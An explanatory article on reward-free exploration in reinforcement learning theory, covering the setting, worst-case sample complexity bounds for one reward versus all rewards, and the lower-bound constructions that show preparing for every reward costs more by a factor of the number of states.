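# How much more exploration it takes to prepare an agent for every reward than for one known reward

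## What is reward-free exploration, and how is its cost counted?

Reward-free exploration is a setting in the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. Usually the agent sees the reward while it learns. In reward-free exploration, it first gathers experience in an unknown environment without any reward. It is then told what the reward is, and must work out a good way of acting from the experience it already has. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) introduced the setting under this name.

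Reward-free exploration is useful because engineers seldom write down the right reward at the first attempt. They adjust it, look at the behaviour it produces and adjust it again, and running a standard learning algorithm from scratch after every change wastes a lot of data. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a recommender system whose designers keep tuning the balance between several conflicting objectives in its reward. A single round of exploration that served every later version of the reward would avoid this repetition, but it has to be more thorough than exploration for one reward. The theoretical question is how much more thorough it has to be.

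### The environment and the goal

Theorists usually model the environment as a finite episodic Markov decision process (MDP) with S states and A actions. The agent interacts with it in episodes of H steps, where H is the horizon. At each step the agent observes the current state, picks an action and moves to a random next state. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state, the action and possibly the step number, and the agent does not know them at the start.

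A reward function r assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every state and action at every step. The reward does not affect where the agent goes next, so the same experience can be used with many reward functions.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the step and may involve chance. The value function of a policy gives, for each state and step, the total reward the agent can expect from there to the end of the episode:

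Vₕ(s) = expected value of rₕ(sₕ, aₕ) + rₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁, aₕ₊₁) + … up to step H, starting from sₕ = s.

V(π; r) is the value of policy π under reward r at the start of an episode, averaged over the possible starting states, and V⋆(r) is the highest value any policy attains under r. A policy π is ε-optimal for r if V⋆(r) − V(π; r) ≤ ε.

A robot starts in a hall with a room on either side, so there are S = 3 states. It can turn left or right, and an episode lasts two steps, one in the hall and one in a room. Because the floor is slippery, turning left leads to the left room with probability 0.9 and to the right room otherwise, while turning right leads to the right room with probability 0.8 and to the left room otherwise. If the reward is 1 in the left room and 0 everywhere else, turning left has value 0.9 and turning right has value 0.2. A policy that turns left with probability 0.8 has value 0.8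 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. This is 0.14 below the best possible value, so the policy is 0.2-optimal but not 0.1-optimal.

If the reward moves to the right room, the best policy is to turn right, with value 0.8, though the hall itself hasn't changed. The robot can compute this new policy without taking another step if it has tried both turns often enough to estimate where they lead, but not if it has recorded only left turns. This depends on the coverage of the data, meaning how often each state and action appears in the data relative to how often any policy could visit them.

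### Exploring first, planning later

Jin and colleagues split the problem into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent plays K episodes without seeing any rewards. Before each episode, it chooses a policy using everything it has recorded so far. The environment then draws a starting state, and the agent follows its policy for H steps, recording the states and actions.

After the last episode, the agent can no longer interact with the environment, and the planning phase begins. The agent receives a complete reward function and must return an ε-optimal policy for it using only the recorded data. It may then receive any number of further reward functions, and must plan for each using the same data. An adversary may design these reward functions after studying the data.

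In the basic method, the agent counts how often each next state followed each state and action, then divides by the number of times it tried that action in that state. It treats these frequencies as the true transition probabilities and computes the best policy for the given reward by working backwards from the last step. The agent knows the reward exactly, so all error comes from the estimated transitions. If those are accurate enough, the resulting policy is good whatever the reward.

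The agent can leave out states that are very hard to reach with almost no loss. In a five-state example from Jin and colleagues, one state is unreachable and no policy reaches another with probability above one in a million. Even if the agent received the maximum reward from its arrival in that second state until the end of the episode, this would add at most H/1,000,000 to the value of any policy.

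The sample complexity of a method is the number of episodes K that it needs to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ might be 0.05. This success requirement is called the "probably approximately correct", or PAC, criterion. Sample complexity counts only episodes, not computing time or poor behaviour during exploration. Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* that ignoring poor behaviour separates this setting from work on regret, the reward an agent forgoes while it learns. Mistakes during exploration would matter in a hospital or on a public road, but the theorems do not account for them.

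### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the price

An upper bound on sample complexity is a number of episodes within which a particular algorithm provably succeeds in every MDP with the given S, A and H. A lower bound is a number of episodes that every possible algorithm needs in at least one MDP of that size, though the MDP may differ between algorithms. Both bounds describe the worst case. When the two bounds have the same rate, theorists call that rate minimax optimal, and no algorithm can improve on it without assumptions that exclude the hardest MDPs.

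A sample complexity of O(g) is at most a fixed constant times g, one of Ω(g) is at least a fixed constant times g, and one of Θ(g) is both. A tilde over the letter means that the bound also omits logarithmic factors, such as log S or log(1/ε). Many upper bounds also include a burn-in term, which grows more slowly than the main term as ε shrinks but often contains higher powers of S, A and H. The burn-in term is the larger of the two unless ε is very small, but comparison tables often leave it out.

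The overhead of preparing for a set of rewards is the sample complexity of doing so divided by the sample complexity of learning for one reward in the same setting. Jin and colleagues wrote of a price of good coverage, and for all bounded rewards in a general finite MDP the overhead equals S, the number of states, up to logarithmic factors. Both sample complexities are worst cases, and the environment that is worst for one reward need not be worst for all of them. The agent explores only once, however many rewards follow, whereas learning M rewards separately, with fresh data for each, takes M times as many samples as learning one.

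### Which rewards the data must serve

Several targets fall between preparing an agent for one known reward and preparing it for every reward. They differ in which rewards the agent must be able to optimize after exploring, and in what it knows about those rewards while it explores.

| Rewards to serve | What the agent knows while exploring | Name |
|---|---|---|
| One reward | The reward, or its values wherever the agent goes | Single-reward learning |
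| A finite list | The whole list | Learning for a known list |
| A finite list | The length of the list | Reward-agnostic exploration |
| Every weighted average of m rewards | The m rewards, but not the weights | Reward mixtures |
| Every reward with values between 0 and 1 | Nothing | Reward-free exploration |

In single-reward learning, also called best policy identification, the agent explores freely and returns one policy for one reward. It can use the reward to guide its exploration, and can stop exploring a region of the environment once it has enough data to conclude that nothing there could match the reward available elsewhere.

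Given a known list of M rewards, the agent must return M policies, each ε-optimal for its own reward, and all of them must succeed together. Chen and Zhang (2026) study this case in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm uses the list to guide exploration. For each reward, it keeps an optimistic and a cautious estimate of what its policies achieve, and it explores more often for the rewards whose two estimates are far apart.

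In reward-agnostic exploration, the agent cannot steer its exploration this way, because the list of rewards stays hidden until exploration is over. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) requires the rewards to be independent of the data, so nobody may inspect the data and then choose a reward they cover poorly. The agent does need some idea of how long the list is. In the algorithm from *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026), the size of the reward class determines how many episodes to collect.

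In the harder version that Zhang and colleagues proposed, called task-agnostic exploration, the agent never receives the reward functions, only random samples of each task's reward at the states and actions in its records. For one task this makes little difference, since a reward has about SA unknown numbers and the transitions have about S²A. For N tasks the rewards have SAN unknown numbers, and no finite number of episodes is enough as N grows without limit. They therefore rank their setting as harder than reward-free exploration, where the agent gets each reward in full. This difference explains why their ranking seems at odds with the table. Li and colleagues and Ridel and Cohen also reveal the rewards in full.

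When the objectives are known but their relative importance is not, an agent must prepare for weighted mixtures of the rewards. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models* (Wang, 2026) studies this case and gives a small example in which good policies for each reward separately are not enough. The example has one state, two rewards and three actions. The first action earns 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second, the second action earns 0 and 1, and the third earns 0.6 under both. An agent that prepares only for the two separate rewards learns to use the first action for one and the second for the other. If a user then weights the rewards equally, either of those actions, or any random choice between them, earns 0.5, while the third action earns 0.6. Wang adds that the example concerns what the agent must output and does not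 by itself prove that mixtures require more data.

The table lists the targets roughly from easiest to hardest. A finite list of rewards is contained in the set of its mixtures, which is contained in the set of all bounded rewards. But reward-agnostic exploration and reward mixtures cannot be strictly ordered, because reward-agnostic exploration covers fewer rewards, while the mixture setting lets the agent see the component rewards from the start.

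### One reward at a time, or all at once

The phrase "ε-optimal for every reward with probability 95 per cent" has two readings. Let loss(r) be the gap V⋆(r) − V(π; r) for the policy π that the agent returns when it receives r. The weaker reading fixes the reward first:

for every reward r in the set, Pr[loss(r) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

The stronger reading puts all the rewards inside one probability:

Pr[loss(r) ≤ ε for every reward r in the set] ≥ 1 − δ.

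Under the weaker guarantee, each reward has a small share of datasets that fail it, and different datasets can fail different rewards. If a dataset had a 1 per cent chance of failing any given reward, and failures for 1,000 rewards were independent, the chance that it served all 1,000 would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Real failures overlap because all the policies are based on the same data, but the weaker guarantee does not ensure this. The difference between the guarantees matters especially when someone chooses the reward after seeing the data or the policies. This can happen without hostile intent, as when a designer watches the agent and then revises its reward.

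If the list of rewards is finite, a guarantee for each reward separately can be turned into one for all of them at once. The chance that at least one of M rewards fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, so it is enough to reduce each chance to δ/M. With 1,000 rewards and δ = 0.01, that means a failure chance of one in 100,000 for each. In good algorithms, sample complexity grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so the stricter requirement adds little to the number of samples needed. But the list must be fixed before the data are collected, and the calculation doesn't work for an infinite set of rewards because there is no finite M to divide by.

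Proofs that cover all bounded rewards need a different method. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) includes the stronger guarantee in its definition by placing "for all reward functions" inside the probability, so that the guarantee holds for every reward at once with high probability. To meet it, the algorithm bounds the error in the estimated value of any policy under any reward, using a quantity that the agent can compute from its visit counts without using a reward. The agent stops exploring when that quantity is small enough. Jin and colleagues likewise prove their result for arbitrarily many rewards chosen in response to the data.

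### A running example and three conventions

This example shows the scale of the formulas for an environment with S = 1,000 states, A = 10 actions and H = 10 steps, and an accuracy of ε = 0.2, with every constant and every dropped logarithm set to one. The reward at each step is at most 1, so the largest possible total is 10 and ε is 2 per cent of it.

The last simplification makes the absolute numbers meaningless. In Chen and Zhang's upper bound, for example, the dropped factor is the fourth power of log(SAH log M/(εδ)), which is about 60,000 with two rewards and δ = 0.05. Wang's upper bound for mixtures contains an explicit constant of 2²⁰, roughly a million. Such factors come from the proofs, and algorithms may do far better in practice. Only ratios between bounds are meaningful, and only if the dropped factors are similar in size in both bounds.

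Ratios in turn are safe only if both bounds follow the same conventions, and published bounds differ in three.

The first concerns whether the transition probabilities can change from step to step. In a time-homogeneous environment they stay the same, so the agent has SA distributions to learn. In a time-inhomogeneous environment they may change, so it has HSA distributions to learn, which typically raises the sample complexity by a factor of H, here 10. In 2020, Ménard and colleagues compared upper bounds for the inhomogeneous case with lower bounds for the homogeneous case, the only ones available for their setting. Their algorithms seemed to miss the optimum by a factor of H, and they suspected that this was because the bounds were for different cases. Ridel and Cohen confirmed this for reward-free exploration in 2026 with an inhomogeneous lower bound that includes the missing H.

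Papers also differ in how they scale the reward. Most allow a reward of up to 1 per step, so an episode's total can reach H. Zhang, Du and Ji (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, cap the episode's total at 1, arguing that ε should measure error relative to the largest possible total. With H = 10, an accuracy of 0.2 on the usual scale is 0.02 on theirs. Because the bounds grow as 1/ε², a comparison that ignores this difference is off by a factor of H², or 100 in this case. Jin and colleagues proved an upper bound with leading term H⁵S²A/ε², which Zhang and colleagues quote as H³S²A/ε². Capping the total is also more general than rescaling each step's reward, because it allows the whole reward to come at a single step, as in Go.

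Finally, researchers measure exploration in different units. Some give the agent a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the agent chooses, and count queries. Others count episodes, each of which yields H transitions. Multiplying episodes by H converts them to transitions, but the two problems still differ, because an agent with a simulator can query a remote state directly, while an agent in an episode has to reach it first. Many simulator results also concern endless interaction with a discount factor γ, and use H for 1/(1 − γ). For one reward, the rate SAH³/ε² appears in both literatures, but in the running example it means 250 million queries with a simulator and 250 million episodes, or 2.5 billion transitions, without one.

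Mixing conventions can hide the extra exploration needed to prepare for every reward. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound of S²A/ε² episodes for all rewards, with homogeneous transitions and a total reward of at most 1. Ménard and colleagues prove an upper bound of SAH³/ε² episodes for a single reward, with inhomogeneous transitions and a reward of up to 1 per step. With 1,000 states (S), 10 actions (A), 10 steps (H) and ε = 0.2, both formulas give 250 million episodes, which wrongly suggests that preparing for every reward takes no extra exploration. An error of 0.2 on a total reward of up to 10 is equivalent to 0.02 on a total of up to 1, and using ε = 0.02 in the first formula raises its figure to 25 billion. Allowing the transitions to change from step to step raises it to 250 billion, which matches the lower bound of S²AH³/ε² that Ridel and Cohen proved. This is 1,000 times the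 single-reward figure, a factor equal to the number of states.

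## How much exploration does one known reward need?

When transitions may change from step to step, learning a near-optimal policy for one known reward takes about SAH³/ε² episodes in the worst case. In the running example, that is 250 million episodes. The lower bound dates from 2020, and an algorithm that matches it at every accuracy followed in 2023. Chen and Zhang still used this rate as their benchmark in September 2026.

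This figure is the number of unknown transition distributions multiplied by the number of episodes needed to test each one. The environment has SAH distributions, or 100,000 in the example. In the hardest environments, the agent needs about H²/ε² episodes for each, or 2,500 in the example. That is surprisingly few, given that each distribution consists of 1,000 unknown probabilities, one for every possible next state.

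### The hardest environments

Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved the lower bound with an environment that resembles a long row of slot machines, one of which pays slightly better than the rest. The agent starts in a waiting state, where it can stay for up to a third of the episode. When it leaves, it moves down a tree of states to a leaf and picks a last action there. That action sends it to a good state or a bad state, with probability one half each, and it stays there until the episode ends. Only the good state gives reward, 1 per step, and rewards start after the latest possible arrival, so the agent loses no reward by waiting.

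One combination of arrival time, leaf and action raises the chance of reaching the good state by an amount proportional to ε/H. The good state gives reward for a number of steps proportional to H, so a policy that never uses this combination falls 2ε short of the best value. An ε-optimal policy must therefore use it at least half the time. There are on the order of HSA combinations, and each episode tests only one of them, which is like tossing a nearly fair coin once. Telling a fair coin from one with a bias of ε/H takes about (H/ε)² tosses, which gives the 2,500 in the example.

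The proof compares these environments with a reference environment in which no combination is special. Suppose an algorithm tests some combination too rarely in the reference environment. If that combination were special, its records would look almost the same, so it would return much the same policy. But no policy can use more than one combination over half the time, so an algorithm that tests many combinations too rarely must fail when one of those is special. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues conclude that the expected number of episodes is at least H³SA log(1/δ)/(3456ε²), provided that ε is at most H/24, δ is at most 1/16 and the tree is shallow compared with the horizon.

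Knowing the reward doesn't help here, because these environments differ only in their transitions. If the transitions cannot depend on the step, the special action works whenever the agent arrives, so the agent doesn't have to search for the right time and the bound falls to H²SA/ε².

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same H³SA/ε² with a simpler construction. Its states come in pairs. One state in each pair gives a reward of 1 per step until the agent falls into the other, which gives no reward for the rest of the episode. Every action has about a 1/H chance of causing the fall, but at each step one action is safer by about ε/H². An episode can now provide a sample from up to H distributions instead of one. But each distribution needs about H³/ε² samples, because a wrong choice at a single step loses only about ε/H in reward,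 so the total number of episodes is the same.

### Why the number of next states does not matter

The best action in state s at step h is the one with the highest value of

Q⋆ₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) V⋆ₕ₊₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′ and V⋆ is the value function of the best policy. The agent knows the reward. What it lacks is the sum, which is the average of V⋆ over the next states, and it can estimate an average without estimating each probability in it.

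The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of samples, however many possible outcomes there are. In the example, V⋆ lies between 0 and 10, so its standard deviation is at most 5, and 2,500 samples give a standard error of at most 0.1. The same samples give poor estimates of the individual probabilities. If all 1,000 next states were equally likely, each would appear 2.5 times on average, and about 80 would never appear. These errors largely cancel in the average because V⋆ is a fixed function that does not depend on which samples the agent drew.

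Chen and colleagues study a learner that uses a simulator to estimate the value of one given policy. For a fixed accuracy and discount factor, the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to the number of states, S, although the policy's transition matrix has S² entries. The learner can therefore know the values accurately while its model of the transitions is still poor. With one fixed reward, it does not need to solve the harder problem of estimating whole transition distributions.

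The agent does not know V⋆ and has to estimate it from the same data. This does not change the main term of the bound, but for years it caused large burn-in terms.

### How the errors along an episode add up

The value of a policy depends on H successive averages, one for each step, and each has its own error. The values at the next step can have a variance of order H². If that happened at every step, the variances would add up to order H³.

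They cannot all be that large. During an episode, the agent's expected total reward is what it has earned so far plus the value of its current state. Each transition can move this expectation up or down. Given what came before, each move averages zero, so the moves are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the episode's total reward. The total lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H². For a deterministic policy in the tree environment of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, for instance, only the jump to the good or the bad state is uncertain.

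If K episodes spread their visits evenly, each combination of state, action and step receives n = K/(SA) samples. The total error is then roughly

√(variance at step 1 / n) + … + √(variance at step H / n) ≤ √(H × sum of the variances / n) ≤ √(H³SA/K).

This falls to ε once K reaches SAH³/ε². If the sum of the variances were H³ instead of H², the same calculation would give SAH⁴/ε², or 2.5 billion episodes in the example.

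### Exploring by optimism

A simulator makes it easy to spread visits evenly. Without one, the agent doesn't know at first which states it can reach or how to reach them. Most algorithms with good guarantees handle this through optimism, which means treating whatever the agent has not yet explored as if it were as good as the data allow.

The idea is easiest to see in a multi-armed bandit, which has a single state and several actions, or arms, with unknown average rewards. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm adds a bonus to each arm's observed average and pulls the arm with the highest sum. The bonus shrinks as the algorithm pulls the arm more often. An arm can have the highest sum because its rewards are high or because the algorithm has rarely pulled it. In the second case, further pulls soon correct the estimate.

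Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to MDPs with an algorithm called Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP). It works backwards from the last step and computes

Qₕ(s, a) = the smaller of H and rₕ(s, a) + (average of Vₕ₊₁ over the recorded next states) + bonus,

with Vₕ(s) set to the highest Qₕ(s, a) among the actions. Up to constants and logarithms, the bonus is √(variance of Vₕ₊₁ / n) + H/n after n visits. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q in every state it meets. Because V carries the bonuses of later steps back to earlier ones, a poorly known state can attract the agent from many steps away.

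With high probability, these estimates never fall below the true optimal values. The gap between the best value and what the agent's policy achieves then depends on the bonuses along its path, which shrink with each visit. The sum of these gaps over K episodes, called the regret, is at most about √(SAH³K). Dividing by K bounds the average gap per episode by about √(SAH³/K), which equals ε when K = SAH³/ε². The algorithm can therefore return one of the K policies it played, chosen at random.

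Choosing one of the K policies at random is inefficient if the failure probability δ must be very small, because a few of the policies may be bad. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues point out that BPI-UCBVI, an algorithm by Ménard and colleagues, matches their lower bound, including its log(1/δ) factor.

A simulator would not improve the rate. With step-dependent transitions, learning with a simulator takes about SAH⁴/ε² queries, which is the same as the number of transitions in SAH³/ε² episodes. So for one reward, having to reach remote states does not increase the order of the number of samples needed.

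### Removing the burn-in term

Optimistic algorithms had reached the main term SAH³/ε² well before 2023, but their burn-in terms were often much larger. Zhang and colleagues list these burn-in terms, and the table adds their size in the running example, where the main term is 250 million.

| Algorithm | Burn-in term | Episodes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-VI (2017) | S²AH³/ε | 50 billion |
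| MVP, first version (2020) | S²AH²/ε | 5 billion |
| UCBMQ (2021) | SAH⁴/ε | 500 million |
| MVP, revised version (2023) | none | 0 |

For UCB-VI, the main term exceeds the other term only when ε is below 1/S, which is 0.001 in the example. The first version of MVP, from *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2020), reduced the power of H but kept the S².

The S² arises because the agent doesn't know V⋆. The usual proof splits the estimated value function into V⋆ and a remainder. The errors in the transition probabilities cancel for V⋆, but the remainder depends on the same data as those errors and may be correlated with them, so its bound contains an extra factor of S. The remainder vanishes as the agent learns, but it can dominate early on.

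Zhang and colleagues avoid the split. The estimated values at step h + 1 use only samples from later steps, while the estimated transitions at step h use only samples from step h. If the visit counts were fixed in advance, the two would be independent and the errors would cancel as they do for V⋆. Because the counts are not fixed, the proof has to cover every possible history of the counts, and in UCB-VI the number of histories grows exponentially with K. The revised MVP updates each estimated distribution only when its visit count reaches a power of two, and uses only the newest half of the samples. Each distribution then changes at most about log₂K times, which leaves so few possible histories that covering them all adds only logarithmic factors.

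According to Chen and colleagues, as of November 2026 MVP was still the only online algorithm proven to achieve optimal regret with no burn-in. The proof covers only environments whose transitions may change from step to step. The question is open for finite-horizon environments whose transitions stay the same.

The rate also leaves out a large factor here. In the upper bound for MVP, this factor is log(SAHK/δ) to the fifth power, or about 44 million in the example with δ = 0.05.

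### Why data for one reward may not serve another

An optimistic agent soon stops trying actions that are clearly worse. Chen and colleagues show that in a bandit with T rounds, the UCB algorithm pulls an arm at most 8 log(T²/δ)/Δ² + 2 times on average if the arm's average payoff is Δ below the best. With Δ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and a million rounds, this is fewer than 1,000 pulls.

The same happens to whole branches of an environment. Suppose a robot starts in a hall with two exits. Turning left leads to the left corridor with probability 0.9, and turning right leads to the right corridor with probability 0.8. Otherwise, either turn leads to a dead end. The right corridor has 100 doors to other rooms. The reward is 1 in the left corridor, 0.5 in the right corridor and 0 everywhere else, so the expected reward is 0.9 for turning left and 0.4 for turning right. The choice between the exits is a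 bandit with a gap of 0.5, and by the formula above a UCB learner turns right fewer than 1,000 times in a million episodes. Since the rooms all give zero reward, the learner may take the same door every time it reaches the right corridor.

Now the reward changes to 1 in a vault and 0 everywhere else. One of the 100 doors leads to the vault with probability 0.6, and each of the others does with probability 0.5. The best policy is to turn right and take the 0.6 door, for a value of 0.48, while any other door gives 0.40. If the robot always used the same door, its million episodes contain no data on the other 99. Even if it spread its visits evenly, it tried each door at most about ten times. In ten tries the best door reaches the vault six times on average, but about 17 of the 99 ordinary doors would reach it seven times or more by luck. The robot cannot identify the best door from these data,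 although they are ample for the first reward and for any other reward that makes the left corridor clearly better.

For the first reward, the robot was correct to avoid the right corridor, and this saved it a lot of exploration. An agent that does not yet know its reward cannot skip either corridor, because either one may turn out to matter.

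## Why does preparing for every reward cost more by a factor of the number of states?

In the worst case, an agent has to test every action in every state at every step even for one known reward. Preparing for every reward takes more samples because the agent has to learn much more precisely where each action leads. With one known reward, it needs only the average of one value function over the next states, but to prepare for every reward it needs nearly the whole distribution over next states, which takes a number of samples proportional to the number of possible next states.

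### A fixed reward and the worst reward

Suppose a single state has a single action, which leads to each of 100 next states with equal probability. The agent tries the action 10,000 times and records where it ends up. If a reward fixed in advance is 1 for 50 of the next states and 0 for the other 50, its true average is 0.5. One sample has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average of 10,000 samples has a standard error of 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005.

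Now suppose that an adversary studies the data before choosing the 50 states. Each next state should appear 100 times, but the counts vary with a standard deviation of about 10. For a bell-shaped distribution, the average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations, so roughly half of the states appear too often, by an average of about 8 visits. If the adversary rewards exactly these states, the data contain about 50 × 8 = 400 too many rewarded visits. The agent then estimates the average reward at 0.54 when the true average is 0.50, an error of 0.04.

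The total variation distance measures this worst case. For two distributions p and q over the next states, it is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)|,

where the sum runs over all next states. This equals the largest difference between the averages that p and q give to any reward with values between 0 and 1. The sum counts the states where q is too high as well as those where it is too low. The two totals are equal and a reward can exploit only one of them, which explains the factor of ½. In the example, the distance between the true and the estimated distribution is about ½ × 100 × 8/10,000 = 0.04.

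The worst error is about eight times the standard error for a fixed reward. Because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, the agent needs about 8² = 64 times as much data, or 640,000 samples, to bring the worst error down to 0.005. For a large number N of equally likely next states, the same calculation gives a factor of about 2N/π, which grows in proportion to N.

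For a reward fixed in advance, an error of 0.04 is eight standard errors and has a probability of about one in 10¹⁵. But there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 states out of 100, and the adversary needs only one that happens to look too good in the data.

Such an error can lead the agent to choose the wrong action when it has an alternative. If a second action earns 0.52 for certain, the agent chooses the first, which it estimates at 0.54, and earns 0.02 less on average.

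### One state with hidden patterns

The example covers only one way of using the data, and a cleverer agent might explore or plan differently. Jin and colleagues proved that no agent can avoid the extra factor in the worst case. The agent only has to return good policies, and it might find them without estimating the transition probabilities well in total variation distance. Their proof therefore uses the policies themselves, showing that in certain environments an observer can work out the transition probabilities from them. The agent can only have got this information from its data, so it must have collected enough data to contain it.

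The basic environment has a start state, A actions and 2n final states. Every action leads from the start to a random final state, where the agent stays. Each action has a hidden pattern that marks half of the final states with +1 and the other half with −1. The action leads to each state marked +1 with probability (1 + η)/(2n) and to each state marked −1 with probability (1 − η)/(2n), where η is a small tilt. With 100 final states and a tilt of 0.24, these probabilities are 0.0124 and 0.0076. The agent knows everything about the environment except the patterns.

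Each action has a list of M candidate patterns, and its true pattern is chosen at random from that list. The proof needs the lists to form a packing, meaning that any two patterns on them agree on between 45 and 55 per cent of the final states and so can be told apart. Two patterns drawn at random nearly always meet this condition, since the probability that they don't is at most 4n·e^(−n/100). M can therefore grow exponentially with n before a bad pair becomes likely. The logarithm of M, which measures the information needed to identify one pattern, is then proportional to the number of states.

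### How the policies reveal the patterns

Suppose the observer wants to know whether a candidate v is the true pattern of action a. The observer picks another action b and one of its candidates w, and asks the agent for a policy for the reward

ν(s) = ½ + ⅓ v(s) + ⅙ w(s)

in the final states. Since v and w are +1 or −1 in each state, the reward is always 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. An action earns more under this reward if its own pattern matches v, and half as much extra if it matches w. The table shows the average rewards for a tilt of 0.24 when w is the true pattern of b, on the simplifying assumption that different patterns agree on exactly half of the states.

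| Candidate v for action a | Action a earns | Action b earns | Any other action earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

If v is correct, a is the best action for every w. If v is wrong, b is the best action when w is the true pattern of b. The observer doesn't know that pattern, so it asks for a policy for every possible w and accepts v only if all of these policies choose a more than half the time.

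When patterns agree on slightly more or less than half of the states, the best action's lead can fall below 0.04, but it always stays above η/12, or 0.02 here. A policy that chooses the best action at most half of the time therefore loses more than 0.01, so an agent whose policies are accurate to within η/24, or 0.01, must choose it more than half of the time. The observer recovers all A patterns by checking every candidate for every action.

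This works only if all the policies are good at the same time. The observer needs a policy for nearly every pair of candidates, about (AM)² rewards in all, and M grows exponentially with the number of states.

### How many samples the patterns require

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how well anyone can identify a random choice among M candidates. If the data contain an amount I of information about the choice, the probability of a wrong answer is at least

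1 − (I + log 2)/log M.

To be right at least half of the time, the observer therefore needs I to be at least ½ log M − log 2.

One try of an action provides very little information about its pattern. The proof measures it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much likelier an observation is under the true pattern than under uniform probabilities. The agent lands in a state marked +1 with probability (1 + η)/2, and this observation contributes log(1 + η), which is at most η. It lands in a state marked −1 with probability (1 − η)/2, which contributes log(1 − η), at most −η. The average is at most

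η(1 + η)/2 − η(1 − η)/2 = η².

The agent must therefore try each action at least (½ log M − log 2)/η² times on average. With a tilt of η = 0.24 and log M = 100, this is about 856 tries. Doubling the number of final states roughly doubles log M, and therefore roughly doubles the number of tries needed.

Trying one action gives no information about another action's pattern, and each episode allows only one try, so the total is of order nA/η² episodes. Since η is 24 times the accuracy ε, this is of order SA/ε². This holds even if the agent chooses each action based on everything it has seen so far.

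With one known reward, the same environment is a bandit with A arms. The agent only has to compare A averages, which takes on the order of A/ε² episodes regardless of the number of final states. So the extra factor of S appears even when only one state has unknown transitions. Jin and colleagues point out that S here is the number of states those transitions can lead to, whereas in most earlier lower bounds it is the number of states whose outgoing transitions the agent has to learn.

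### Many states and long episodes

Jin and colleagues combine n copies of the start state to obtain a second factor of S. The copies form the bottom layer of a binary tree, and they all lead to the same 2n final states. The agent knows the tree's deterministic moves, so it can reach any copy. Each copy's hidden patterns are independent of the others'. The environment has at most 4n states, so n is a fixed fraction of S.

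The agent passes through only one copy in each episode and learns nothing about the others, but it must be ready for rewards that send it to any of them. For each copy x, the proof uses rewards that give 1 on arrival at x, 0 elsewhere in the tree, and ν in the final states. The tilts are so small that no choice of copy and action can gain enough expected reward from the final states to make up for missing the reward at x. A policy within ¼ of the best value must therefore reach x at least half of the time, and it must also choose a good action there. The observer can then decode the patterns of all n copies. Learning one copy takes on the order of SA/ε² episodes, so learning all of them takes on the order of S²A/ε².

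The remaining factor of H² comes from the length of the episode. The agent stays in its final state and receives ν again at every step, so it receives ν at least H/2 times if the tree takes up no more than half of the episode. A bad choice at copy x therefore loses at least H/2 times as much reward as it would if the agent received ν only once. The agent reaches x at least half of the time, so an ε-optimal policy must be accurate to within 4ε/H there. Replacing ε with 4ε/H multiplies the bound by H²/16, which gives the final rate of S²AH²/ε².

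The theorem states that every algorithm with a success probability of at least ½ needs this many episodes in expectation, up to a constant, if

- there are at least two actions,
- S is at least C log₂ A and H is at least C log₂ S, for some constant C, and
- ε is at most 1/4 and at most H/48.

The condition on S ensures there are enough patterns, and the condition on H ensures the tree fits into the episode. The limit of H/48 keeps the tilt at or below 1, because a larger tilt would make some probabilities negative. The bound applies even to policies that use randomness or remember the whole episode, and even if transitions and rewards stay the same at every step.

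The constants in the proof support a narrower range of ε than the theorem states. An accuracy of 4ε/H at each copy requires a tilt of at least 48ε/H, but the argument that the agent must visit copy x assumes a tilt of at most 1/(8H), so ε must be at most 1/384. This does not affect the rate, which describes how the required exploration grows as ε shrinks.

### The missing factor of H

When transitions stay the same at every step, learning for one known reward takes on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes, so preparing for every reward takes more by a factor of S. When transitions may change from step to step, the lower bound of Jin and colleagues still holds, but it is a factor of H below the best upper bound. Li and colleagues wrote that researchers widely conjectured that the lower bound should be higher by that factor.

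Ridel and Cohen proved this with two changes to the construction. They add an action that lets the agent wait at the top of the tree until as late as step H/4, and they give every copy a new set of hidden patterns at each step. The trip down the tree always takes the same number of steps, so the time at which the agent leaves the top determines which set of patterns it encounters. The environment now contains about n × H/4 separate problems, and each episode provides one sample from one of them.

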